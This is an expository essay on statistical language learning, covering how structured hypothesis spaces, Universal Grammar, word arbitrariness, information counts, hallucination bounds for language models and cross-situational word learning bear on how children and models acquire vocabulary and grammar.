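# Statistical Language Learning and the Structure of the Hypothesis Space: Words, Grammar and Innate Knowledge

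## What makes a hypothesis space structured or unstructured

Statistical learning is learning from frequencies and co-occurrences in the input, without explicit teaching. Infants can do it before their first birthday. Language models, which are computer programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word in very large collections of writing, can do it too. Most linguists and psychologists accept that children use such statistics when they learn a language. They disagree about what else children need, especially whether they must start with some knowledge of what languages are like.

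Whatever a child has heard so far fits many possible vocabularies and grammars, so counting alone does not pick out an answer. The child also needs a set of candidate answers, called the hypothesis space, and a way of choosing among them. The space might contain all lexicons (pairings of words with meanings) or all grammars. How much the child learns from each observation depends on how the space is organised.

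### Six lexicons and two grammars

Suppose an invented language has three words, *dax*, *wug* and *fep*, and three meanings, "cup", "dog" and "tree". If each word has one meaning and no two words share one, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible lexicons. Once the learner finds out that *dax* means "dog", two lexicons remain, but the learner knows only that *wug* does not mean "dog". In a language of 1,000 words, learning one word would rule out just one of 1,000 meanings for each of the others. If words can share meanings, the three-word language has 27 possible lexicons, and *wug* could still mean any of the three things after the learner has learned *dax*. Children do seem to lean towards something like the one-to-one assumption, preferring to give a new word a meaning that has no word yet. Psychologists call this preference mutual exclusivity.

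If the only open choice in a grammar is whether the verb comes before its object, as in English *see the penguin*, or after it, as in Japanese, the learner has two possible grammars. One clear sentence rules out one of them and settles the order of every later verb and object, including verbs the learner has never met. Linguists call a point on which grammars differ, and which the learner must set, a parameter. Another parameter is whether speakers may drop the subject of a sentence.

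It is tempting to conclude that words are hard because there are so many possible lexicons. But the number of grammars grows very fast too. As the linguist Lisa Pearl, in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, points out, *n* yes-or-no parameters give 2ⁿ grammars. With 22 parameters that is about 4.2 million, slightly more than the 3.6 million one-to-one lexicons for ten words and ten meanings. The two spaces are about the same size, yet a learner who has found the right grammar can order the words of endlessly many sentences, and a learner who has found the right lexicon knows ten words. (Finding the grammar is still hard. Pearl stresses that many sentences fit several grammars: a surprised *Jack's climbing what?!* suits a language that leaves question words in place, though the speaker is using English.)

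A structured hypothesis space excludes some answers, ranks some above others, or lets evidence about one item bear on other items. An unstructured space does none of these, so the learner must learn each item separately. Whether a space is structured therefore depends on what the items are. If the 22 parameters are independent, the learner learns nothing about the next from setting one, and the parameters are as unconnected as a list of words. The sentences are still connected, because one setting governs all of them.

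### Four ways for structure to enter

The most direct way to structure a hypothesis space is to exclude some hypotheses. Jeffrey Lidz (2010), in *Language Learning and Language Universals*, holds that learners simply do not consider grammars outside a limited space. The main reason for wanting such limits is that children learn from positive evidence, meaning examples of what the language contains, which gives them no direct signal when a guess allows too much. Pearl, in *Building Theories of Acquisition Using Quantitative Approaches*, reviews decades of mathematical work and concludes that learning from positive evidence alone requires restrictions on the space, and that attention to probabilities does not help much without them. Lidz, who favours innate restrictions, conceded in 2010 that their practical benefit had in many respects remained "a promissory note", because linguists had asserted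 that a well-defined space makes learning possible more often than they had shown how.

Ranking is gentler. A learner may keep every hypothesis available and still favour some of them. The standard way to write this down is Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *D* proportional to a product:

P(*h* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*)

P(*h*) is the prior, the plausibility of the hypothesis before any data, and P(*D* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the hypothesis. Excluding a hypothesis is then the extreme case of ranking it low. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the learner hears, while one with a very small prior can still become the most probable given enough evidence.

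In Pearl's example, grammar C allows ten sentences, and grammar N allows those ten and ten more. If the true grammar is C, no sentence the child hears will contradict N. Linguists once proposed an innate rule for such cases, the Subset Principle, which tells the child to prefer the smaller grammar. But suppose the child gives both grammars a prior of 0.5 and assumes that speakers use all the sentences of their grammar equally often. Each of the ten shared sentences then has probability 1/10 under C and 1/20 under N, so hearing one makes C twice as likely as N. After five such sentences, C is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. The child comes to prefer the smaller grammar without a special rule. The prior still matters, since a child who began by thinking N 32 times as likely would need those five sentences to consider the two grammars equally likely.

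Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. In a Bayesian learner it is the prior. (In Pearl's example the priors are equal, and the likelihood favors C because C gives each of its sentences a higher probability.) It is an open question how much inductive bias comes from excluding hypotheses and how much from ranking them. The linguists Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that in large neural networks the hard limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the soft preferences inside it.

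The word-order example was so easy to learn because its items were linked, and such links can reach further than a single rule. Pearl imagines a child who has noticed that English verbs come before their objects (*see the penguin*) and that *could* comes before its verb (*could see*). Both patterns fit a more abstract one, in which the main word of a phrase, its head, comes first. A hypothesis like this, about what narrower hypotheses are like, is called an overhypothesis. It lets the child guess that *penguins on icebergs* is about penguins rather than icebergs, without having heard a phrase of that type before.

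A fourth way to structure a hypothesis space is through the choice of units the learner counts, which determines the differences the counts can show. In *Syntactic islands and learning biases*, Pearl and Sprouse (2012) built a learner that counts the sequences of phrases between a question word and the place where listeners interpret it. English speakers accept *What does Jack think that Lily said?* but reject *What do you wonder whether Jack bought?* If the learner treats all embedded clauses as one type, both questions yield the same sequence, and no amount of data will separate them. If it labels clauses by the word that introduces them (*that*, *whether*, *if*), the second question contains a sequence that never occurs in speech to children. Pearl and Sprouse leave open why a child would choose those labels over others.

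### Where the structure comes from

People often confuse the question of whether a hypothesis space is structured with the questions of whether its structure is innate and whether it is specific to language. Pearl and Sprouse separate these questions. A bias may be innate or come from earlier experience, and it may be specific to language or domain-general, meaning that it serves many kinds of learning. All four combinations can occur.

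The ability to track frequencies is probably innate and domain-general. A preference for data in which several cues agree is, on Pearl and Sprouse's classification, learned and domain-general. Parameters, as Noam Chomsky conceived them, are innate and language-specific, meaning that a child is born with them and uses them only for language. *Theory and predictions for the development of morphology and syntax* (Pearl, 2020) gives an example of a learned, language-specific bias. A child might notice that one cluster of words contains many names for concrete things, and from then on expect a new word for a concrete thing to behave like the others in the cluster. The psychologist Steven Pinker had proposed that nearly the same link, between nouns and concrete things, is innate, so the content of a bias does not reliably show whether it is innate or learned.

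Universal Grammar is the proposed innate, language-specific knowledge that limits which grammars a child considers. Pearl and Sprouse count a theory as a Universal Grammar theory if it includes even one innate, language-specific bias, whether that bias restricts the hypotheses or the way the child learns.

The usual argument for Universal Grammar starts from the need for a restricted hypothesis space. It must also show that earlier learning could not have supplied the restriction and that no general feature of human minds supplies it. Pearl holds that statistical learning "only works in tandem with a predefined hypothesis space", which seems right, but a child could get the space for one problem by solving an earlier one. The earliest learning needs a space too, so something must be innate, though it need not be specific to language.

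A domain-general method can also depend on language-specific help. Pearl and Lidz (2009), in *When Domain-General Learning Fails and When It Succeeds*, modelled how children learn what *one* stands for in phrases like *another one*. Their general-purpose algorithm failed when it learned from all the available data, and they argue that it needs a language-specific filter on that data.

### Why words look like the hard case

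The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known statement of the difficulty with word meanings in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying the language of a people no outsider has met. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "rabbit". The linguist can test the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in other scenes and noting whether the speaker agrees. But the speaker would give the same answers if the word applied to undetached parts of rabbits, to brief stages in the life of a rabbit, or to the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of one. It would help to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but the linguist would first have to know how the language expresses "same", and the answer can be made to fit another translation of "gavagai"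 by changing the translation of "same". Quine was writing about translation, not about children. He thought the linguist gets past the problem by assuming that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits but none for rabbit stages, an assumption that would now be called an inductive bias.

Children usually face a milder problem. A child might hear a word for "rabbit" when a rabbit, a fence and some grass are in view. Referential uncertainty is the number of meanings a word could have, as far as the learner can tell, on one occasion of use, and here it is at least three. "Fence" is an incidental meaning, which is a wrong meaning that the situation suggests. If the child next hears the word when a rabbit and a bucket are in view, the child can drop "fence" and "grass". Comparing situations in this way is called cross-situational learning. A global learner tracks every word-meaning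 co-occurrence, while a local learner tracks only the meaning it guessed. Mathematical proofs show how quickly such learners can succeed, but comparing situations cannot remove Quine's own alternatives, because rabbit parts are present whenever rabbits are, so those can be removed only by exclusion or ranking.

A separate difficulty is that knowing some words gives little help with others. In *Course in General Linguistics*, published in 1916 from notes on his lectures, the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure called the bond between a word's sound and its concept arbitrary. Nothing about the idea of a sister leads to the sounds of French *sœur*, and the same animal is *bœuf* on one side of a border and *Ochs* on the other. By "arbitrary" Saussure meant unmotivated, and he added that individual speakers cannot change a word at will once a community has settled on it. He thought words like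 *tick-tock* were a minor objection because they are few and partly conventional. French and English, for example, have different words for a dog's bark. A mapping is arbitrary, then, if a learner cannot predict one pairing from others. Saussure did not extend this claim to everything in language, because he thought that language as a system is "ruled to some extent by logic". This logical part corresponds roughly to grammar.

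### The main camps

In *How Nature Meets Nurture*, Lidz and Gagliardi (2015) divide theories of acquisition into knowledge-driven and input-driven ones, and place themselves on the knowledge-driven side. Chomsky argues that positive evidence underdetermines grammar, so the child must start with an innate, language-specific space of grammars. Charles Yang keeps that space and adds a statistical learner that raises or lowers the probability of parameter values as sentences come in. Lidz adds that Universal Grammar also determines what evidence the child looks for.

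Lila Gleitman and John Trueswell work mainly on words. They hold that a learner makes one guess at a meaning and keeps it until a later scene contradicts it, and that sentence structure narrows the guess. In Pearl's example, people who hear *The little girl blicked the kitten on the stairs* assume that the girl did something to the kitten, though they don't know what blicking is.

Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist, and Jeffrey Elman, who trained early neural networks on sentences, treat abstract grammar as a result of learning rather than its starting point. On their view, children generalise from particular expressions, using abilities they also use outside language. Lidz and Gagliardi describe learning in this tradition as essentially a form of memory. Tomasello would probably want more emphasis on children's understanding of what speakers intend.

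Joshua Tenenbaum, Amy Perfors and Steven Piantadosi build Bayesian learners. They agree with Chomsky that the hypothesis space needs rich structure, but they rely on ranking and overhypotheses more than on exclusion, and they try to use only domain-general principles such as simplicity. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Terry Regier showed that an ideal learner of this kind, given child-directed speech, chooses grammars with nested phrases over simpler alternatives. Pearl and Sprouse note that nested grammars already had to be among the learner's options.

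Language models have reopened the argument over hard limits on the hypothesis space. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge that the models handle syntax very well and seem to have no language-specific bias, so such limits may be unnecessary. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports the counterargument that models need trillions of words because they lack human-like inductive biases, but adds that training can instil such biases. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) gives the example of a network that was trained on many languages sampled from a space of possible ones and then learned new languages quickly. The commentary calls what the network acquired a version of Universal Grammar, which in this case is specific to language and present before exposure to a new language, but learned.

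## What arbitrary pairings cost a learner, and how arbitrary vocabularies are

In an arbitrary vocabulary, learning one word gives little help with the next, whatever method the learner uses. This makes it possible to quantify the burden on the learner. Whether real vocabularies are this arbitrary depends on what the learner can observe about each word besides its sound.

### Learning from random labels

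Imagine 1,000 items, each assigned one of ten labels by the roll of a ten-sided die. A learner sees 300 of the items with their labels and must then label all 1,000. With a good memory, it gets those 300 right. It can only guess the other 700, with a one in ten chance each time, so it should get about 70 of them right, for a total of 370, or 37 percent. The learner may well notice patterns in the 300, because random data are full of them, but these are accidental and won't hold for the other 700. A bigger neural network or a more careful prior would still average 37 percent. To reach 90 percent, the learner would have to see about 889 of the labels.

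The general version of this argument is the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose two items remain unseen and each is labeled "yes" or "no". There are four possible labelings: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. A learner that guesses yes-yes gets two right in one case, one right in two cases and none right in the last, for an average of one. Every other guess also averages one. For any number of items and labels, if all labelings are equally likely, every method has the same average score on items it has not seen.

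Some learning methods can still be better than others in practice, because the theorem assumes that all labelings are equally likely, which is false of most of the world. If verbs come before their objects in the first thousand sentences of English, they will do so in the next thousand. But the theorem does rule out a method that generalises with no inductive bias.

Mathematicians can measure whether a space of hypotheses is closer to the die or to English word order. For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of items that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Take the made-up family of rules "all words longer than *k* letters are verbs". Some of these rules make *dog* a verb and others don't, but none makes *dog* a verb and *giraffe* not a verb. The family therefore cannot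 label the two words in all four ways, and its VC dimension is 1. A few examples are enough to place the cutoff fairly well. If instead any of 1,000 words may or may not be a verb, with no rule behind it, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings are possible. The VC dimension is then 1,000, and the learner has to hear about nearly every word.

A hypothesis space needs at least 2ⁿ hypotheses to label *n* items in every possible way. Thirty yes-or-no parameters give about a billion grammars, so the VC dimension of that space is at most 30, however many sentences the language has. This is a good way to make precise the idea that structure helps a learner with grammar, but it makes the child's task look easier than it is. The VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs when someone marks each one "yes" or "no", and children hear almost entirely positive evidence. It also doesn't measure how much work it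 takes to search a billion grammars.

### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Thirty independent parameters, each with two equally likely settings, therefore take 30 bits. If a vocabulary pairs 60,000 words one to one with 60,000 meanings, the first word has 60,000 possible meanings, and picking one takes log₂ 60,000 ≈ 15.9 bits. The second word has 59,999, and so on. The total is log₂(60,000!), or about 870,000 bits, an average of a little over 14 bits per word.

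That is about 108 kilobytes, so storage isn't much of a problem. Getting the evidence is harder, because each word's 14 bits have to come from some experience with that word. To know 60,000 words by the age of 18, a child would need to learn about nine a day. Doubling the vocabulary slightly more than doubles the number of bits the child has to learn, while the grammar still takes 30 bits.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how many bits an adult speaker of English has learned. They aimed only for the right order of magnitude and gave a range for each part of the language.

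| What the speaker learns | Lower bound (bits) | Best guess (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| Word frequencies | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |

For syntax, they counted the ways to group the words of each of 111 textbook sentences into nested pairs. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 such groupings, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. They then added up the bits for all the sentences, assuming that the sentences share almost no structure. For word meanings, they treated the meaning of each of 40,000 words as a small region in a 300-dimensional space. From distances in a dictionary-like database, they estimated that locating a word takes about one bit per dimension, which gives 12 million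 bits for all the words.

The syntax figure is probably too low. It covers only how words group together and leaves out other knowledge, such as the fact that English speakers reject *What do you wonder whether Jack bought?* Some knowledge is also hard to classify as grammar or vocabulary. English speakers say *give her a book* but not *donate her a book*, which is a fact about grammar that they seem to store verb by verb. Still, the syntax estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 17,000 to match the best guess for word meanings. Even the lower bound for word meanings is about 400 times the upper bound for syntax.

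Arbitrary pairings account for less than 5 percent of the best guess of 12 million bits, though. Pairing 40,000 words with 40,000 meanings that the learner already has takes 553,809 bits, which is the lower bound. The rest is the information in the meanings themselves. Mollica and Piantadosi add this up as if knowing one meaning never helped a learner with another, but a child who knows what a terrier is already knows most of what there is to know about a poodle.

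They conclude that if any language-specific knowledge is innate, it most likely helps with word meanings, because learners must acquire so much more information about those. I don't think that follows from the counts alone, since a bit count measures how much a learner must take in, not how hard it is to get. Someone who points at a dog and names it may deliver 15 bits in a second, while one bit about grammar may take months to learn if most sentences fit both settings. The usual case for innate grammar is that learners get too little evidence, which could be true even if grammar takes few bits.

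### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are a good modern test of the argument about random labels, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Language models often get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that such models must produce falsehoods about facts like these at a certain rate, even if their training text contains no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the proof in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

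In their setting, each question has one correct answer, which nature picks at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. The model trains on *N* examples. Let *s* be the share of those examples whose question occurs only once in the training data, leaving out the ones whose answer is "I don't know", and let *E* be the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Then, with probability of at least 99 percent, whatever the training method:

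error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly the difference between the probability the model gives its more confident answers and their frequency in the training data.

The share of facts that appear once matters because of an old idea of Alan Turing's. If 20 percent of the questions seen so far have come up only once, there is about a 20 percent chance that the next question will be new. The model has no information about the answer to a new question, so if it names a date it will be wrong 364 times in 365. A model with a perfect memory would still make these errors, because they come from facts it never saw, but it would get the facts it saw once right. The theorem uses the facts seen once only to estimate how often unseen ones will come up, and does not claim that models forget them.

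If *s* is 20 percent, the facts are birthdays and calibration is perfect, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and about 8 percent for a million. For 10,000, the correction terms are so large that the bound gives no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above *s*, so the bound is close to the best possible when *N* is large.

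A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by replying "I don't know" to everything, but it would then be a poor model of its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to models that have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further to be helpful or accurate. The proof also assumes error-free training data, a single way of writing each fact, and questions that come from the same distribution in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where those three assumptions fail.

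In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested whether the earlier version of the bound could be turned into a formula that predicts the actual error rate. They found that the weights on its terms varied greatly with the type and size of the model and with the data, so the theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate but doesn't predict it. *Innovation* (2026) separates the original theorem's claim that calibrated models must make some errors from its claim that the error rate is roughly the probability of meeting something unseen, and adds new lower bounds on the rate. It also loosens the arbitrariness assumption so that some unseen statements may be up to *r* times as likely to be true as others. This seems a useful way to treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree.

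Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a learner with perfect data but too little memory to store every random fact uses its memory best by giving high confidence to some falsehoods as well as to the facts, rather than by forgetting some facts or abstaining. Random facts have no pattern the learner could use to compress them, so it has to lose some detail to make them fit.

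Children do not face quite the same pressure, since a child who has never heard the word for something can point at it or say nothing. But if words really are like birthdays, children have the same underlying problem.

### How much the sound of a word gives away

Vocabularies might not be arbitrary in several ways. Dingemanse, Blasi and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitrariness, iconicity and systematicity in language*, distinguish iconicity, where the form of a word resembles its meaning, from systematicity, where statistical regularities in the forms of words predict how speakers use them. *Cheep* is iconic. The ending *-ed* is systematic, because it is a strong sign that a word is a verb about a past event, even though it doesn't resemble the past.

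Monaghan, Shillcock and colleagues (2014), in *How arbitrary is language?*, measured the relation between sound and meaning across 5,138 one-syllable English words. They measured the distance in sound between each pair of words by counting the changes in features such as voicing that would turn one word into the other. They measured the distance in meaning by comparing which other words tend to occur within three words of each. If similar sounds went with similar meanings, the two distances would correlate. They shuffled the meanings among the words 10,000 times to see how much correlation chance would produce.

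The real vocabulary was more systematic than the shuffled ones (*p* < .0001), but sound accounted for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in meaning, which is too little to be much help in guessing what a word means. The result survived the removal of words with endings, such as *warmth*, and of words with a shared ancestor, such as *gleam* and *glimmer*. Among 5,604 words of any length that can't be divided into smaller meaningful parts, the correlation was between .009 and .016, depending on the measure of sound.

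Monaghan and colleagues found more systematicity in the words that children learn early, and suggest that it may help children discover that words have meanings. That could be right, but systematicity would not teach them many words. Among the 300 simplest words that children know by the age of four, the correlation was .045, which again accounts for only about 0.2 percent of the variation. *Not just form, not just meaning* reports in its subtitle that children learn words with consistent form-meaning mappings earlier. It also notes that earlier studies had not allowed for how many other words are similar to a given word in sound and in meaning.

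Correlations over a whole vocabulary could hide strong links between particular meanings and sounds, and comparisons between languages do find some. In *Sound-meaning association biases evidenced across thousands of languages* (2016), Damián Blasi and colleagues examined lists of up to 100 basic words from nearly two-thirds of the world's languages. They found that a considerable proportion of the meanings were strongly associated with particular speech sounds. Words for "nose", for example, contain an *n* more often than other words do. But *The sound of swearing*, an article on swear words in different languages, notes that many languages have a word for "nose" without an *n*. If hearing an *n* doubled the probability of "nose", it would provide one of the 15.9 bits needed to pick one meaning from 60,000.

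Hayakawa and Marian (2023), in *Sound-meaning associations allow listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, played 45 pairs of opposites, in nine foreign languages, to people who spoke only English. In every language, the listeners did better than chance at matching the two words in a pair to their meanings. This shows that sound carries some information about meaning, even in languages people don't know. But choosing between two options takes only one bit of information, and a child who hears a new word has far more than two possible meanings to choose from.

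Word families reduce the load much more. Someone who knows *dog* has almost nothing more to learn for *dogs*, and someone who knows *learn* can usually work out *learner*. Mollica and Piantadosi cite estimates that people know 20,000 to 80,000 separate word forms, but that a typical college student knows only 12,000 to 17,000 families (one study found more than twice that). Pairing 12,000 to 17,000 families with meanings takes about 145,000 to 215,000 bits, compared with 870,000 for 60,000 unrelated words. The reduction is a little smaller than this suggests, because some words, such as *business*, no longer mean what their parts suggest. People also know perhaps 25,000 idioms, most of which they probably can't work out from the parts.

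Words for similar things occur in similar contexts, so if they also sound alike, the listener has little left to tell them apart by. This is a problem for a language that makes every word predictable from its meaning. John Wilkins, a founder of the Royal Society, designed such a language in the seventeenth century. All his words for plants began with *g* and all his words for animals with *z*, and further letters narrowed the category. Monaghan and colleagues recount that Wilkins himself wrote *Gade*, "barley", where he meant *Gape*, "tulip".

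Monaghan, Christiansen and Fitneva (2011), in *The arbitrariness of the sign*, taught people invented words for objects and actions. People learned the meanings better when the sounds were arbitrary, but only if a marker word (*weh* before objects, *muh* before actions) told them which category to expect. They propose that arbitrariness helps people learn individual meanings, while systematicity helps them sort words into categories. If so, a vocabulary should be arbitrary where learners need to distinguish things and regular where they need to group them, as English roughly is.

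### Matching words to things without examples

All these measurements compare a word's sound with its meaning. A learner also hears which other words a word occurs with, and that pattern is not arbitrary. Suppose a learner has noticed that the similarity in use is 0.6 between *dax* and *wug*, 0.4 between *dax* and *fep*, and 0.1 between *wug* and *fep*. From looking around, it has also learned to associate dogs and trees with a strength of 0.6, dogs and cups with 0.4, and trees and cups with 0.1. Only one of the six possible lexicons makes the two sets of numbers agree, the one in which *dax* means "dog", *wug* means "tree" and *fep* means "cup". The learner can find it without anyone ever pointing at anything. With only two words, there would be one number for the words and one for the things, so both possible lexicons would fit.

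Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, checked whether real data have this property. They built one system of similarities based on 840 billion words of web text and another based on which things appear together in about nine million photographs. They then sampled thousands of ways to match concepts across the two systems, from almost entirely wrong to almost entirely right, and computed how well the similarities agreed for each.

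With 10 concepts, the correlation between how well the two systems agreed and how accurate the matching was came to only .16. It rose to .67 with 30 concepts, .96 with 100 and .98 with 300. Each extra word adds to the work of memorising arbitrary pairs, whereas each extra concept here makes the others easier to match. Adding a third system, built from sounds, helped when there were few concepts, as did choosing the words that children learn earliest.

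The figure of .98 means that better matchings tend to score higher, not that a learner would get 98 percent of the words right. A wrong matching can still score higher than the correct one. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the agreement by only 0.16 percent on average, compared with 1.31 percent for swaps between groups. The method therefore separates pears from violins much more easily than pears from apples. Roads and Love also gave no way to find the best matching, and 300 concepts allow 300! possible matchings. Most of their image data came with labels for the objects, so the hard work of dividing the visual world into concepts was already done, though they also got fairly good alignment from a network that worked from pixels alone.

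Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, searched for the matching of picture categories to category names that made the similarities in existing image models agree best with those in existing language models. Ten categories have only 3.6 million possible matchings, so a computer is certain to find the best one. With the best image model, the search matched 80 percent of the categories correctly on one collection of pictures and 100 percent on another, compared with 10 percent by chance.

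Larger problems were harder. Accuracy was high for some sets of up to about 40 categories, but Schnaus and colleagues had used the correct answers to choose sets that would match well, so the result shows that such sets exist but not that a learner could find them. When they let a computer sort the pictures into ten groups by itself, the best accuracy was 51 percent. Their search time also grows with the fifth power of the number of categories, so doubling the categories multiplies the work by 32. Some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no obvious picture to match.

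How far this can go depends on how similar the two systems are. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that large networks converge on the same representation of the world whatever kind of data they learn from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found much less agreement than the hypothesis suggests. Using captioned images, they compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image with those of its caption. The overlap was 13.5 percent among 1,024 items but only 0.8 percent among 15 million. In a small collection, an image model and a text model will both match a car with another car, but among millions of items the image model matches it with a car in the same pose and the text model with a caption about the same make. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*,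 found slightly more support. Correcting for the size of the networks removes most of the large-scale agreement, but agreement about which items are neighbours remains. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a small collection even close neighbours test only broad categories, and I find this reply persuasive.

These results concern existing networks, and a different kind of training may bring the two systems closer. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that an image network and a text network will learn the same arrangement of the world, up to a rotation, if each learns to treat two views of the same scene as equivalent. The theorem assumes an idealised world in which, among other things, every caption fully determines its scene. In a test with 100 picture categories and no paired examples, their text network put the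 correct name among its top five guesses 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the best earlier result and 5 percent by chance. The network was trained on text that accompanies web images, which is much closer to what pictures show than ordinary conversation is.

They also show how much a few paired examples could add. If two systems differ only by a rotation, knowing as many pairs as the systems have dimensions is normally enough to determine the rotation, and therefore every other pairing. Their text network has 384 dimensions, so in the ideal case 384 named things would determine the names of all the rest. Real systems differ by more than a rotation, but combining a few pairs with unpaired data seems to work in practice too. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) aligned image and language models using a small number of image-caption pairs and a large amount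 of unpaired data, and did better than methods that used only the pairs. Children similarly hear a great deal of talk about things that are not in front of them, and hear some words while the right thing is in view, though usually with several other things the speaker could have meant.

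## Proofs about learning word meanings from ambiguous scenes

The simplest cross-situational learner, called the eliminative learner, starts by treating every meaning as possible for a word. It rules out a meaning the first time someone uses the word in a situation that does not suggest it. When only one meaning remains, the learner knows the word. It is a global learner because, for every word, it has to keep track of all the meanings that have been suggested every time the word was used.

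In the 1990s the computer scientist Jeffrey Siskind turned this idea into working programs. *Lexical Acquisition as Constraint Satisfaction* (Siskind 1993) describes a strategy that learned as many as 10,000 words from 20,000 utterances. *A computational study of cross-situational techniques for learning word-to-meaning mappings* (Siskind 1996) gives the example of a learner who hears *John lifted the ball* and *Mary lifted the block* and understands what happened each time. John, Mary, the ball and the block each appear in only one event, so the meaning of *lifted* can contain only what the two events share, causing something to go up. Siskind offered the program as proof that an algorithm can solve a simplified version of the child's task, but left open whether children solve it this way.

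Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Cross-situational learning*, worked out exact probabilities for a simple case. Suppose a word has one true meaning and five possible wrong ones, and each use suggests the true meaning and three of the wrong ones, chosen at random. After one use, the learner has three wrong meanings left. After the second, the learner has three left with probability 1/10, two with probability 6/10 and one with probability 3/10. At least one must remain, because any two sets of three out of five overlap. After the third use, the learner has an 18 percent chance of knowing the word.

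If there were fifty possible wrong meanings and each use still suggested three, the word would be easier to learn, because each wrong meaning would be less likely to recur. The difficulty therefore depends much more on how often wrong meanings recur than on how many there are.

### How long a whole vocabulary takes

Suppose a language has *W* words that speakers use equally often, in random order. Each word has *M* incidental meanings. When someone uses a word, the situation always suggests its true meaning, and suggests each incidental meaning with probability *a*, independently of the others.

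If *M* is 100 and *a* is 0.5, each use removes about half of the remaining wrong meanings, and after 14 uses the learner knows the word with more than 99 percent probability. For a vocabulary of 100 such words, the learner needs 20 uses of every word to remove all 10,000 wrong pairings with 99 percent probability. If words occur at random, the learner needs more uses on average, because some words occur less often than others.

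To allow for this, let *t* be the number of words the learner has heard, counting repeats. A given word comes up on average once in *W* words, and a given incidental meaning is missing from a fraction 1 − *a* of those uses. The learner therefore strikes out that meaning at the rate

*r* = (1 − *a*)/*W*

per word heard, and the meaning survives *t* words with probability e^(−*rt*). The learner knows the vocabulary when it has removed all *WM* wrong pairings, which has probability

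*L*(*t*) = [1 − e^(−*rt*)]^(*WM*).

Let ε be the share of learners who may still be unfinished, say 0.01. Setting *L*(*t*) equal to 1 − ε and solving for *t* gives the learning time:

*t\** = −(1/*r*) ln[1 − (1 − ε)^(1/(*WM*))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 words with 100 incidental meanings each, *a* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the rate *r* is 0.005 and *t\** is about 2,760 words, or 28 uses of each word. For 60,000 words, a common estimate of an adult's vocabulary, *t\** is about 2.4 million, or 40 uses of each word.

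The number of uses needed per word rises so little because *t\** is very close to (*W*/(1 − *a*)) ln(*WM*/ε). Dividing by *W* leaves the vocabulary size only inside the logarithm, so doubling the vocabulary adds about 1.4 uses per word when *a* is 0.5. The total number of uses therefore grows only slightly faster than the vocabulary, even though this learner's hypothesis space has no links between words.

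Real speakers use a few words constantly and most words rarely. Zipf's law is a good approximation: the frequency of the *k*th most common word is proportional to 1/*k*. In a vocabulary of 60,000 words, the rarest then comes up about once in 695,000 words, instead of once in 60,000. Holehouse and Blythe (2018), in *Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory*, give the learning time for this case as

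*t\** = (*WZ*/(1 − *a*)) × Lambert(*WM*/ε).

*Z* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*W*, which is about 11.6 for 60,000 words. Lambert(*x*) is the number *y* for which *y* × e^*y* = *x*, and it grows roughly like a logarithm. With the same *M*, *a* and ε as before, *t\** is about 24 million words, ten times the figure for equally common words. By then the learner has heard the rarest word about 35 times.

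Holehouse and Blythe estimate that a child hears about 142 million words by age 18 at 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, or about 32 million at 600 words an hour for 8 hours a day. The 24 million is within both estimates. If *a* is 0.9, the learner needs about 120 million words, which is within only the higher estimate.

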